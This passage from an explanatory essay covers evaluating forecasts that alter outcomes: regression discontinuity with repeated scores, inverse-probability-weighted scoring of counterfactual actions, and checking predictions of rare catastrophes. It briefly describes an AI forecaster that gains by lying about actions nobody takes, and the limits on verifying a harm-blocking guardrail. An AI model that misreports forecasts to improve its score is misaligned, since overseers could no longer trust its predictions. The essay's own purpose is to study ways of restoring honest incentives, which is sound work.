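When developers keep updating a prediction model, the outcomes of earlier patients affect the scores of later ones. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues deal with this by calculating what each patient would have scored under the other versions of the model and threshold, then comparing patients with similar sets of scores. In one simulation, a programme adjusted its threshold every 100 patients so that it referred about 30% of them to preventive care. At the final threshold, referral actually raised attendance by 24.7 percentage points, and the method estimated 24.0. The evidence comes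 only from simulations, and a hospital using the method would need to be able to reconstruct its old models.

Comparing patients just above and just below an alert threshold is less reliable when patients are scored repeatedly. Some evaluations of hospital alerts use each patient's highest score during the stay, but an early alert may have changed the patient's care and therefore the later scores. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) shows that the group just above the threshold can then contain sicker patients than the group just below. In an invented example, alerts reduce the risk of a bad outcome by four percentage points, but the comparison shows a one-point increase.

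In that example, early care lowers some patients' later scores and raises others'. Sicker patients whose scores fall join the group just above the threshold, while healthier patients whose scores rise leave it. Equal numbers join and leave, so the check for a jump in the number of patients finds nothing. Using the first score avoids the error if early and late alerts have the same effect. Hait has not shown that this happens in a real hospital.

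Even a sound comparison of patients just above and just below a treatment threshold measures only the effect of treatment there. It can't show whether the predicted risks are accurate, because a score that is twice the true risk can still divide similar patients into treated and untreated groups.

### Forecasts for actions that nobody takes

An AI that forecasts the result of each possible action has the same problem as a model of untreated risk. People take only one action, so the forecasts for the others can't be scored. In Othman and Sandholm's example, this is why a forecaster can gain by lying.

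Yiling Chen and colleagues later showed how to restore the incentive for honesty. People choose among the actions at random, giving every action some chance, and may strongly favour the one that looks best. They then divide the predictor's score by the probability of the action they took. With s for an ordinary proper score, $p_a$ for the forecast under action a, and π(a) for the chance of taking it, the expected score is

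$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[s(p_a,Y^a)]}{\pi(a)}=\sum_a \mathbb{E}[s(p_a,Y^a)].$$

The probabilities cancel, so influencing them doesn't improve the predictor's score. In the same example, honest forecasts of 50% and 25% now have an expected score of −1.26. Falsely reporting 20% for the better action now lowers the expected score to −1.48 instead of raising it.

Dividing by π(a) is called inverse probability weighting, and the requirement that every action have some chance of being chosen is called positivity. In medical records, positivity depends on what doctors did, and without it researchers lack data on some actions. If the predictor responds to rewards, a lack of positivity also removes its incentive to predict honestly for actions that people will certainly reject. Chen and colleagues proved that strict incentives for honesty require positivity.

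The chance of choosing the treatment that looks worse can be tiny, but people must be willing to act on it. A hospital that sets it at 1% must give that treatment to one patient in 100. It also multiplies the score in those cases by 100, so a few cases largely determine the predictor's reward. Hudson's competing predictors don't require giving anyone the worse-looking treatment, but they have less incentive to report their true estimates for actions that nobody takes.

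### Forecasts of rare and catastrophic events

Forecasts are hardest to check when an AI predicts a disaster that could happen only once. Suppose one predictor gives a catastrophe a 1% chance each year and another gives it 5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90% if the first is right and 60% if the second is right, so ten such years would barely distinguish the two predictors.

Warnings are even harder to judge, because people try to prevent the predicted event. Suppose an AI forecasts a 30% chance that a power grid will collapse this winter, the operators act, and the grid survives. The forecast may have prevented a collapse, or it may have been a false alarm. A hospital could compare patients whose doctors saw a warning with patients whose doctors did not, but the operators have only one grid and can't make that comparison.

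Erasing an oracle's answers at random works like a hold-out set and has the same drawbacks. If developers erase 1% of answers, they need 50,000 comparable questions to get 500 they can score. For a catastrophe, there may be no comparable questions, and hiding a real warning could be disastrous, so the case against withholding answers is stronger here than it is for sepsis alerts.

Randomising actions doesn't solve this problem either. To score a forecast that releasing a dangerous virus would kill millions, people would have to allow some chance of releasing it, which any sensible safety rule would forbid. The Guardrail proposed by Bengio and colleagues blocks answers whose predicted effect on harm reaches a limit, so its operators would never see whether those answers would have caused harm. They could compare answers just below the limit with answers just above it, but for those above it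 they would see only what happened after the answers were withheld. If the harm at the limit has a probability of one in a million, there is a 99% chance that 10,000 released answers would show no harm.

Developers can test the same predictor on smaller, more frequent events. A software company could withhold forecasts for 500 randomly chosen minor flaws. If attackers exploited 16% of them, the standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points. Developers could also ask the predictor about past events missing from its data. Both tests could expose a bad predictor. But relying on a good result for catastrophes means assuming that the predictor is as accurate and honest about rare disasters as about minor flaws. People could test this assumption only by observing the disasters they are trying to prevent.

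The table lists what each kind of evidence can check directly, or with the stated assumptions.

| Target | Records from before deployment | Outcomes after deployment | Forecast withheld at random | Treatment randomised | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated risk, or a risk for each option | By weighting, if the records contain the doctors' reasons | By weighting where treatment still varies, or near a strict threshold | By weighting, as in the old records | Yes, for people who enrol and keep to their option | The same patient's outcome under the other option |
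| Usual-care risk | Yes, by counting | No, if the forecast changes care | Yes, apart from what doctors have learned from the model | No, because chance replaces the doctors' choices | Present care by doctors who never had the model, once all have used it |
| Risk in use | No | Yes, for the number announced | Shows whether announcing it helped | No, unless doctors still choose treatment after reading the forecast | The results of numbers nobody announced |
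| Risk of a one-off catastrophe | Few or no comparable cases | One outcome at most | Rarely acceptable | Rarely acceptable | Whether a warning prevented the event |
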